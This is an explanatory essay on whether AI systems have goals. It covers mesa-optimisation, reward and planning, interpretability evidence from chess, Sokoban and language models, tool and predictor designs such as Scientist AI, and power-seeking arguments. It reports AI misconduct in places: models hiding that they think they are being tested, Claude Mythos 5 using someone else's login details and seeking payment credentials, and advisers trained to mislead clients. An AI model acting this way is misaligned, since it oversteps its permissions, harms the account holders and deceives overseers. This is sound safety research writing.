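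Hubinger and his colleagues worried most about a learned optimiser that detects it is in training and whose objective covers what happens afterwards. Scoring well would serve that objective, whatever it was, because a poor score would lead training to change it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

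Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, attacked a different assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). People often suppose that a network trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. In the simplest version of that training, each weight w changes as follows:

w ← w + η · R · ∂ log p / ∂w

Here R is the reward and p is the probability the network gave to the action it took. Suppose the network has one weight and two possible actions, and p = 1/(1 + e^−w). If w is 0, the network takes each action half the time. With η at 1, a reward of 1 raises p to 62%, a reward of 2 raises it to 73%, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The reward only sets the size of the change. The network need not receive R as an input or represent it.

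In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this action, which concerned rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but that gives it no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses.

Turner is right that the formula doesn't make a network want reward, but it doesn't prevent this either. If the robot once pressed the button by accident, training would make it more likely to press it again. A language model trained on thousands of tasks with different graders might also learn that it helps in every task to work out what the grader checks. Turner's claim is about what to expect by default, so such cases would limit it but not refute it.

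Turner and Hubinger agree that a network's goals may differ from the standard used to train it. But Hubinger's hypothesis is about a search guided by one objective, while Turner expects many separate tendencies, each triggered by situations like those in which it formed.

On a third view, a language model's goals belong to the character it is playing. The model learned from text by people with many different aims, and predicting a miser's letter requires some grasp of what misers want. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this view with a guessing game. A model says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user gives up, the model names an object, but if it regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a model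 might have no particular goal until the conversation gives it a character who has one.

Companies then train the model further so that it usually plays one helpful character. Anthropic's alignment team works on "the ideal persona" for Claude, according to the company's *Alignment* page. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the character view, in which training selects a whole character along with all its goals.

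The three views make different predictions. If a network has an objective of its own, that objective should stay the same when a prompt assigns the network a new character. If the goal belongs to the character, it should change when the character does. If training has left only a collection of tendencies, the network should follow a familiar cue even when doing so achieves nothing.

### Looking ahead in chess

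Some of the clearest evidence of planning comes from games. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, so any look-ahead must happen inside it.

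Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small program that learns to read information from activations, to predict where White's second move would land before White had made the first. The probe was right 92% of the time, while the same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights.

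A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Jenner and colleagues also altered the activations. They used activation patching, which meant running the network on a slightly different position and copying the activations for a single square into the original run. They measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the square where White's *second* move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that differed between the two positions, lowered them by only 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

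This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead. It is weaker evidence of a learned optimiser, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. They also chose puzzles where looking ahead was especially likely to matter.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They applied its output stage after each layer to see which move it favoured at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but later layers overrode it. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The network's separate estimate of the chance of winning favoured the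 correct move 97% of the time.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted its activations to counter that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The preference didn't serve the training objective in these positions, since the search results used as training targets would have put almost all their weight on the solution. So a network can compute a winning plan and then play a different move. This fits Turner's picture of competing tendencies better than it fits the idea of a single search controlling the network's behaviour.

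### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that played on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure, but it passes each position through its layers three times before it moves, which allows more computation than a single pass.

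Bush and colleagues count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict two things about each square from the network's activations: whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. The simplest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, so they could do little calculation of their own, but they still did far better than similar probes given only the board.

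The decoded predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one example, it replaced a short route that would not have worked with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. By altering the plans inside the network, the researchers could steer it into forming and carrying out the plans they wanted.

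*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a Sokoban network forms plans. Some groups of activations hold segments of a path, and the network's filters extend each segment by a few squares on every pass. Shorter paths generally join up first, and another filter then suppresses competing paths. The same filters can also weaken a path, which lets the network backtrack. The study criticises the earlier probes for giving weight to activations that merely correlate with the plan as well as those that hold it. A probe can therefore predict a plan correctly without isolating the parts that produce it. Editing activations with such a probe may still work, because the edit changes the relevant activations along with the rest.

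*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls the network "a model organism of mesa-optimization", meaning a small system for studying learned optimisers. It is a good candidate because it compares routes and rejects bad ones. It also developed its own method, whereas the small transformers that Hägele and colleagues trained only had to copy an existing optimiser. But as far as anyone has shown, it plans to put boxes on targets, which is what its training rewarded. It therefore supports Hubinger's claim that training can produce a search, but not his further worry that the search will pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded.

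### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, plans ahead even though it produces one token at a time. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activity that they had matched to the word "rabbit" was already present before the model began that second line.

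When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green" instead, the model ended the line with "green" and chose the earlier words to fit. So the planned word affected the whole line, as one would expect if the model was writing toward it. This is steering toward a target, but the target lasted for only one line, and the model had it because it was asked for a rhyming couplet.

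### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B by testing its behaviour and probing its network. The model received a complete map as text and had to reach a marked square, choosing one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from fully open to maze-like. For each combination of size and wall density, they made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

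On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest. All of its moves did on open grids, but only 67% did in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the target, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task and did not simply have a bias toward moving in a particular direction, such as right.

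When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the target in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When there was no door, it still picked up the key, which was now useless, in 17% of runs. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the target and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. It reached the target in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on identical grids without a key.

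The two results with useless keys suggest that the pull of a key often decided between equal routes but seldom drew the model off its route. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a familiar cue triggers the tendency, much as Turner's account predicts, although the model probably learned it from text rather than from reward.

GPT-OSS-20B writes out reasoning before each move. The researchers recorded its activations just before and just after this reasoning, and trained probes to recover what occupied each square and the model's next ten moves. The move decoder had to output all ten moves at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on its own earlier ones.

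| What the probes recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning |

The decoded maps were blurred and showed walls poorly, but they placed the model and its target within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. Reasoning seems to replace some of this general picture with information about what to do next. The activations contain some information about later moves, since decoding them beat random guessing, which would get the next move right 25% of the time and five in a row about 0.1% of the time. But random guessing is a weak comparison. Routes across a grid often continue in one direction for several squares, so a decoder that knew only the general direction would also beat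 it.

Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given the blurred map decoded from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They infer that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the agreement must be luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. In the most maze-like grids, where there is usually only one good move, the agreement fell to 37%.

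Altering the activations mostly failed to change the model's choices. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the model or its target was somewhere else. This worked only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the answer. Patching a single layer at the tokens between the prompt and the reply, where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The evidence that this model acts on the decoded map and plan is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the chess and Sokoban networks.

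### From a plan to a lasting objective

If altering a decoded plan changes behaviour in the expected way, the network is choosing its present action partly based on later ones. Neither the tax calculator nor Alexander's blue-minimising robot does this. The plan also shows which result the network is working toward at that moment.

A plan decoded from a network doesn't show that the network will seek the same result in its next task. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a target square on a grid, and their probes found traces of a route to it. When the next grid had the target in a different place, the model went there instead. A decoded map shows even less about objectives, because Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that any agent good enough at many long tasks has a world model, regardless of who chooses the tasks. A lasting objective would have to appear as plans for the same kind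 of result across many tasks, including tasks in which nobody had asked for that result.

None of these studies included that test. It couldn't be run on the chess and Sokoban networks, which have nothing to plan about except their games. The useless key comes closest, because the model kept drifting toward keys that nobody had asked for. An experimenter could move the key further from the route and measure how long a detour the model would make. If it regularly walked ten extra squares for a key, and its activations contained a route to the key from the start, an objective would explain this better than an association.

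### A classifier for goal-directed networks

Since a probe has to look for a particular plan, it would be useful to have a general test for whether a network has goals at all. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train one. They generated small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. In half of them they placed rewards at random and computed the best policy, and in the other half they chose a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sorts of policy apart. If q is the probability it gives that a policy π came from the first group, the score is

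G(π) = q ÷ (1 − q)

A policy that the classifier rates 80% likely to be reward-seeking scores 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and one it rates 50% likely scores 1. The most useful feature was whether a policy ever chose to stay in the same state forever. Reward-seeking policies did so less often and tended to pass through states with more exits. Turner had earlier linked these features to power-seeking, in work on what the best policies for many different rewards have in common.

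Xu and Rivera also trained copies of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. For some copies they calculated the loss from one random token in each text, and for others from every token. They meant the one-token loss to resemble rare rewards, which an agent has to plan further ahead to reach. A classifier could tell the two kinds of model apart from their activations, even on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. This shows that the choice of loss detectably changes a model's activations, but it is poor evidence about goals, because calculating the loss from one random token doesn't obviously teach a model to pursue anything distant.

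Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity also applies to Xu and Rivera's classifier, which gives a mouse's policy a single score. That score can't show whether the mouse wants any cheese or only cheddar, or even whether it wants cheese rather than water, because the classifier estimates only whether the policy is good for *some* reward. Xu and Rivera weren't trying to identify the goal, and a high score might still be a useful warning, but someone who received it would next need to find out what the system's goal was.

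### How far current methods reach

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of networks, used to aim for a full account of how a model works. Lindsey reports that the team has shifted toward work that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because a full account has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. So although researchers can trace how a small network pushes boxes, nobody has a comparable account of how a leading language model chooses what to do over a long task.

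There is a growing need for ways to find a model's plans without relying on its written reasoning. Reading that reasoning is the easiest method, but Lindsey expects it to work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

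*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for translating activations into ordinary language. Two copies of a model are trained together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other techniques.

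Such checks are necessary because the training explicitly rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a sentence about what a model intends could help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still be partly wrong. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models already use tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

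## Can a useful AI system be built without goals of its own?

Because nobody can yet reliably tell what goals a large language model has, some researchers would prefer to build systems without any. Such a system still has to serve people who have goals, so every design has to put the goal somewhere. The proposals range from a small change in what a program does with its results to a new way of training AI.

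### Programs that only advise

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for such systems. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the institute where Yudkowsky worked for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The driver can ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone. He describes the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one instruction:

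| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise P, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Describe that action and its likely results to the user | Carry out the action |

Stockfish is a tool when a commentator uses it to analyse someone else's game, and an agent when it plays. It uses the same scoring rule in both cases, but during analysis the commentator decides what to do with the result.

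Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think, including what to learn and which of countless possible answers to pick. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that existing software runs powerful searches and still works as a tool. If more data would help, a tool could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person. This is a good answer for programs in which a programmer wrote the two steps separately, and he limits his claim to those. A trained network may not keep the steps separate, so Christiano's argument that a goal can arise unplanned matters here.

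Others told him that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the remedy is to stop people from launching such agents. That may be right, but it means tools are safe only as long as someone prevents people from turning them into agents.

### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to AI as a whole. His EA Global talk *Reframing superintelligence* (2018) describes a service as doing something someone wants in bounded time with bounded resources. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, could do everything people hope a single superintelligent agent would do.

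He uses translation as his model of a safe service. The system takes in text, outputs a translation, and stops. Knowing more about chemistry or psychology would improve its translations, but nothing in the task rewards it for using that knowledge to do anything else. In his view, strong optimisation for quality and speed even discourages other activity, because that activity wastes computation.

Drexler treats larger jobs the same way. Some theorists worry that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that it would not be sensible to treat cancer research as one task. Different systems would model cells, design experiments and compare funding proposals, while people would oversee the trials, as the law already requires. The goal of curing cancer would belong to the people and institutions involved, and each system would have only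 its part of the work.

A service that gives advice might still manipulate its clients. Its incentive to do so depends on exactly what its developers optimise. In an invented example, a plan is worth 100 to a client who follows it. The client accepts the plan 50% of the time if the system describes it frankly, and 90% of the time if the system plays down the risks.

| What developers optimise | Frank description | Risks played down |
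|---|---|---|
| Results: chance of acceptance × value if accepted | 50 | 90 |
| Results given acceptance: value if accepted | 100 | 100 |

Developers who optimise for results will therefore train the system to mislead. Optimising for results given acceptance doesn't reward misleading advice, but the tie in the bottom row means that it doesn't reward frankness either, so developers would have to check for frankness separately. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

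He sees no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent, and he warns that interacting services might start to behave like an agent. He also thinks people will probably build general agents unless somebody prevents it. But he expects people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose among them when the decision is strategic.

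### The pull toward agents

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. One is economic. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, and faster computers divide the rest of that time by k, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person. Making the program's own part ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement to that part can make the process more than twice as fast. So the better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. The person may also stop improving the results. When people and programs first played chess as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly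 losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to observe can learn from less data. For example, suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest harmful dose of a drug among 1,023 doses. If it chooses each dose after seeing the previous result, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. If it must choose every dose in advance, it has to test all 1,023 to be certain.

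The economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. The coding agents Claude and Codex write and run software without asking a person to approve every step. In January 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's widely read AI newsletter carried the headline "My agents are working. Are yours?"

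In the same issue, *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services rather than as one inscrutable agent. This also seems fair, since most language model agents take a job from a user, finish it and stop, and Drexler always counted agents with a bounded task among the services. He was less accurate about how companies would build these services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his report for neglecting foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. When one network supplies thousands of services, a bad tendency in it can appear in all of them.

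In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler still maintains that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, "without autonomous agents pursuing their own agendas". Anthropic's incidents suggest that agents' own agendas are only part of the problem. Claude Mythos 5 had a bounded task, but this didn't limit the means it used. Optimising for a task discourages wasted effort, but it doesn't discourage using someone else's login details when that helps with the task.

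It is harder to judge Gwern's second claim, that agents are also more intelligent. Language models probably got most of their knowledge from predicting fixed text, without acting on anything, which is evidence against the claim. But companies then used reinforcement learning to make them much better at long tasks, which supports it.

### Predictors with no preferences

If prediction alone supplies so much ability, one could try to build a system that only predicts. *FAQ*, a 2023 online essay, calls a system *goal agnostic* if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. For example, a language model can write the moves of a chess player trying to win or, given a different prompt, those of an antichess player trying to lose all their pieces. Each preference comes from the prompt, and the model as a whole has neither.

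Having no unconditional preferences isn't enough to make a system safe. The essay imagines a machine with a switch that makes it either do nothing or try to bring about the worst possible outcome. It has no unconditional preference, but it is still dangerous. The definition therefore also requires that a random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser. A broad language model is more like a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which is disastrous, and a few lines of ordinary dialogue are enough to find a useful one. The comparison is only an illustration, and the rarity of the disastrous position offers no protection from someone who looks for it on purpose.

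According to the essay, training produces this property. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 90% to the move that a chess player makes. Its loss is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. If a preference for losing pieces, learned from antichess games, lowers the probability to 60%, the loss rises to 0.74 bits. Gradient descent will therefore remove the preference from predictions of chess games and keep it in predictions of antichess games. As developers add other games, essays, computer programs and physical measurements to the training data, fewer and fewer preferences would improve every prediction, until none would.

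The argument depends on several conditions:

- The training data must be broad. A model trained to predict only one person would reproduce that person's preferences.
- Training must grade each prediction separately. A model might make later text easier to predict by choosing an odd word now, but on fixed text this only raises its loss.
- Later training must not rely heavily on distant rewards. If a simulated walker gets 100 points for reaching a far-off line and nothing otherwise, it may exploit a bug that launches it sideways at seven times the speed of sound. A reward that leaves the method so open also leaves open which goals the network learns.
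- Users must not prompt the model to behave as a dangerous agent.

According to the 2023 essay, GPT-4 and Claude 2 departed only slightly from the ideal. Companies have since used more reinforcement learning on long tasks, so by the essay's standard the agents of 2026 are further from that ideal. The essay also considers whether a network could contain a hidden search process that predicts well only to protect some other aim. It argues that this is unlikely because training would penalise the aim throughout the period before the network was capable enough to hide it. This argument about gradual training is reasonable, but it is weaker if the aim does not reduce accuracy during that period.

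A commenter raised a different problem: a system without goals could set off something vast and irreversible because it had not worked out the consequences. A careful agent that wanted a good outcome would have checked, so removing goals eliminates a reason to avoid harm as well as one source of it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can also affect the world through people who believe it. Suppose it publishes the chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. To use invented numbers again, either 5% or 99% would turn out to be correct, because customers would stay calm if they read 5% and panic if they read 99%.

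| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 |

Both forecasts are accurate, so wanting to be accurate doesn't determine which to publish. But the panic is easier to predict than the calm, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do better by causing the panic. Training on past data doesn't create this incentive, because the data is already fixed. A company could reintroduce the incentive by accident if it ran several versions of the system and kept the one with the best forecasting record. Krueger and colleagues similarly found that selection among short-sighted learners favoured those that invested in the future.

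*FAQ* accepts that a prediction about its own effects may not have a single determined answer, but argues that the prompt usually contains enough information to determine one. It adds that a model would consistently make harmful forecasts only if something had already biased it toward them. This is plausible, but even one bad forecast can do serious harm, such as leading to a bank's failure.

Traffic advice shows the same effect without any choice between forecasts. Gwern points out that people act on Google Maps' advice, so the advice changes the traffic that Google Maps predicts. If it sends each driver along the quickest route, all of them can end up with slower journeys than before. Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a harmless tool, therefore changes the routes many drivers take, although it has no preference about where they go.

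### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal is to train the predictor so that it is never rewarded for its effects on the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to remove the goals, and limits the system's actions to stating probabilities.

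The answer to a question averages over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ_theories P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

For example, suppose the data give a 70% chance that a chemical is nearly harmless, making 1% of exposed people ill, and a 30% chance that it damages the liver, making 40% ill. The probability that an exposed person falls ill is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 12.7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%.

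The world model would learn to produce theories in proportion to their probability given the data. It would then generate synthetic examples to train the inference machine. With the data and starting assumptions fixed, each question has only one correct probability, so a machine that always gave it could not choose answers for their effects. A real network, however, would only approximate that probability. Since training from scratch would take time, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes adapting an existing model in the short term as a *guardrail*, which estimates the harm that another AI's actions could do.

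Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the theory further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would first rewrite the training data to separate what people said from what is true. If someone wrote online that everyone should buy tin, the data would record that this person made the claim, and when. "The price of tin will rise" would be a separate statement, whose truth is unknown. The predictor would learn to explain why people write such posts, rather than learning to write them as an ordinary language model does.

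They also require that neither the training objective nor the choice among versions dep`end on what happened after a prediction was published. This would stop a company from selecting the version that caused the bank run, and it rules out reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world.

A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. If p₁ is the predicted chance of harm with the answer and p₀ the chance without it, the system withholds the answer when

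ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% gives a difference of 2.3, while raising it from 10% to 11% gives only 0.1. With α at 1, the system would withhold the answer in the former case and release it in the latter, although the increase from 10% to 11% is slightly larger in percentage points. The rule is thus strictest about harms that would otherwise be very unlikely.

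Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. For a serious harm to get past the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in training rewards them directly. The result depends on these assumptions. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes, and that if the data fail to reveal a danger, both the predictor and the guardrail will miss it. They also specify what the rewriting of the data must achieve, but don't give a finished method. They therefore argue for how a system built to their specification would behave, but don't test one.

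The design also has a component that chooses what to think about, as Yudkowsky said any such system must. For hard questions, an "Explainer" proposes a small set of relevant statements, which the predictor judges and averages over. If the Explainer never proposed the theory about liver damage, the answer about the chemical could fall from 12.7% to 1%, even though the predictor correctly judged every statement it received.

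### Asking which action would work

Bengio and his colleagues recognised from the start that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a user who repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, has other software act on the answers, and feeds the results back in. This setup runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. It would also fit Flint's definition of an optimising system, because after a setback the next question would start from the new situation.

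The goal would then be in the loop, in code that people can read and change, and the predictor would have no reason to resist the change. That is an advantage over a network whose goals nobody can find, but it doesn't make the goal safe. Suppose the loop's goal is to publish a software package by tonight. The predictor estimates that asking the site's staff for help has a 30% chance of working and that using a stolen account has an 80% chance. Even if both estimates are accurate, a loop that picks the action most likely to work will use the stolen account. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor inside an agent, and they rely on the guardrail to block actions like this one.

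Even a single question can lead to an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the AI's owner has, and the AI itself may be the owner's most powerful resource. An accurate answer to "which plan would work best?" could therefore be to let the AI run things, even if the AI doesn't want to. Whether an agent results depends on how the answer is used. If a person follows every recommendation without checking it, the effect is the same as if a program loop carried out the recommendations automatically.

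### What each design costs

| Design | Where the goal is | Main loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | With the user | A person has to read and carry out every result |
| AI services | In each task, and with whoever ordered it | Someone has to divide up the work and set its limits |
| Goal-agnostic predictor | In the prompt | Developers must avoid heavy training on distant rewards, which helps with long tasks |
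| Scientist AI | In separate code around the predictor | It can't learn from the effects of its answers, and it withholds some of them |

These losses are small when people mainly want an answer, such as a forecast, a diagnosis or a check of someone else's plan. They are larger for long projects, because hard tasks need persistence and a person or a loop has to supply it. The difference depends on the speed of the work. A Scientist AI could recommend each of the ten doses to test and leave a technician to run the tests. If a test takes a week and a person takes an hour to approve it, approval adds about 0.6% to the time. In high-speed trading, a one-second delay could make the system useless.

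A loss of ability could do the most damage when the Scientist AI is used as a guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. If Gwern is right that acting makes systems more intelligent, companies will keep improving their agents by training them on results in the world, a method the Scientist AI's designers have ruled out. The Scientist AI might then fall behind the agents it is supposed to check.

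## How can the steering of goal-driven software be limited?

Designers who can't do without goals need ways to limit how a system pursues its goal. Their options depend on how the goal got into the system.

### Where the goal is written

A planner is a program, such as the chess engine Stockfish, that predicts what each available action would lead to and compares the predictions with a stated goal. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise anything, designs planners that keep the world model separate from the decision rule and take the goal as a number. The designer can read, change or delete that number.

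In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which is just as easy to read and edit. But as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the trained network may not have adopted the reward as its goal. Any goal it has is somewhere in its weights. Editing the reward does nothing until someone retrains the network, and nobody can yet reliably check how retraining affected the goal.

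An instruction to a language model agent is a sentence in a prompt, so anyone with access to the prompt can rewrite it. But its effect also depends on the network's existing tendencies, which Ou's coding agents had too. Anthropic's tests showed that models differ in how much their behaviour changes when they are given new information about what is allowed.

| How the goal enters | Can the designer read it? | Change it? | Remove it? |
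|---|---|---|---|
| Target given to a planner | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, and the planner then has nothing to choose by |
| Reward used in training | The reward, but not the goal the network learned | Only by retraining, with uncertain results | Not reliably |
| Instruction to a language model agent | The instruction, but not the tendencies behind it | Yes, though the agent may not follow the change fully | The instruction, but not the tendencies |

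### Why different goals need the same means

An agent can cause trouble even if its goal is harmless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to share them. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to run. It also has reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a later version with a different goal would stop working toward the present one. Money, computing power and better technology are also useful for almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers counteract them.

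Giving the agent a modest goal may not help. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to recount them in case it had made a mistake. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises its chance of success will keep checking unless another action would serve its goal better.

Bostrom's argument holds only under certain conditions. An agent may not gather resources if they cost more than they would contribute to its goal, or if stronger competitors already hold them. It may not want more knowledge if it can rely on expert advice. Knowing that an agent has a reason to acquire money also isn't enough to predict how it will try to get it. For example, few people would have predicted that Mythos 5, given a security exercise, would look for payment credentials.

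Turner and Tadepalli give a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose the video-game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, Pac-Man has to survive to get what he values most. Their theorem covers any decision procedure that is retargetable, meaning that for every setting that makes it choose from a small set of outcomes A, n different rearrangements of that setting make it choose from a larger set B. For such a procedure, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

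The result holds whether the procedure maximises utility, always picks the worst outcome, or accepts anything above a threshold. It doesn't hold for a program that goes left whatever its settings are. A program also has to be competent enough to reach the larger set. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning algorithm from 2015 never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for collecting items could steer it to the rooms beyond. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are generally more retargetable, which would make the tendency stronger as AI improves.

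The tendency to survive also depends on what can be retargeted. If only one of five first moves in the game avoids death, most ways of assigning rewards to the moves themselves would lead the player to die. The player tends to survive only when the settings assign value to later outcomes, most of which require being alive.

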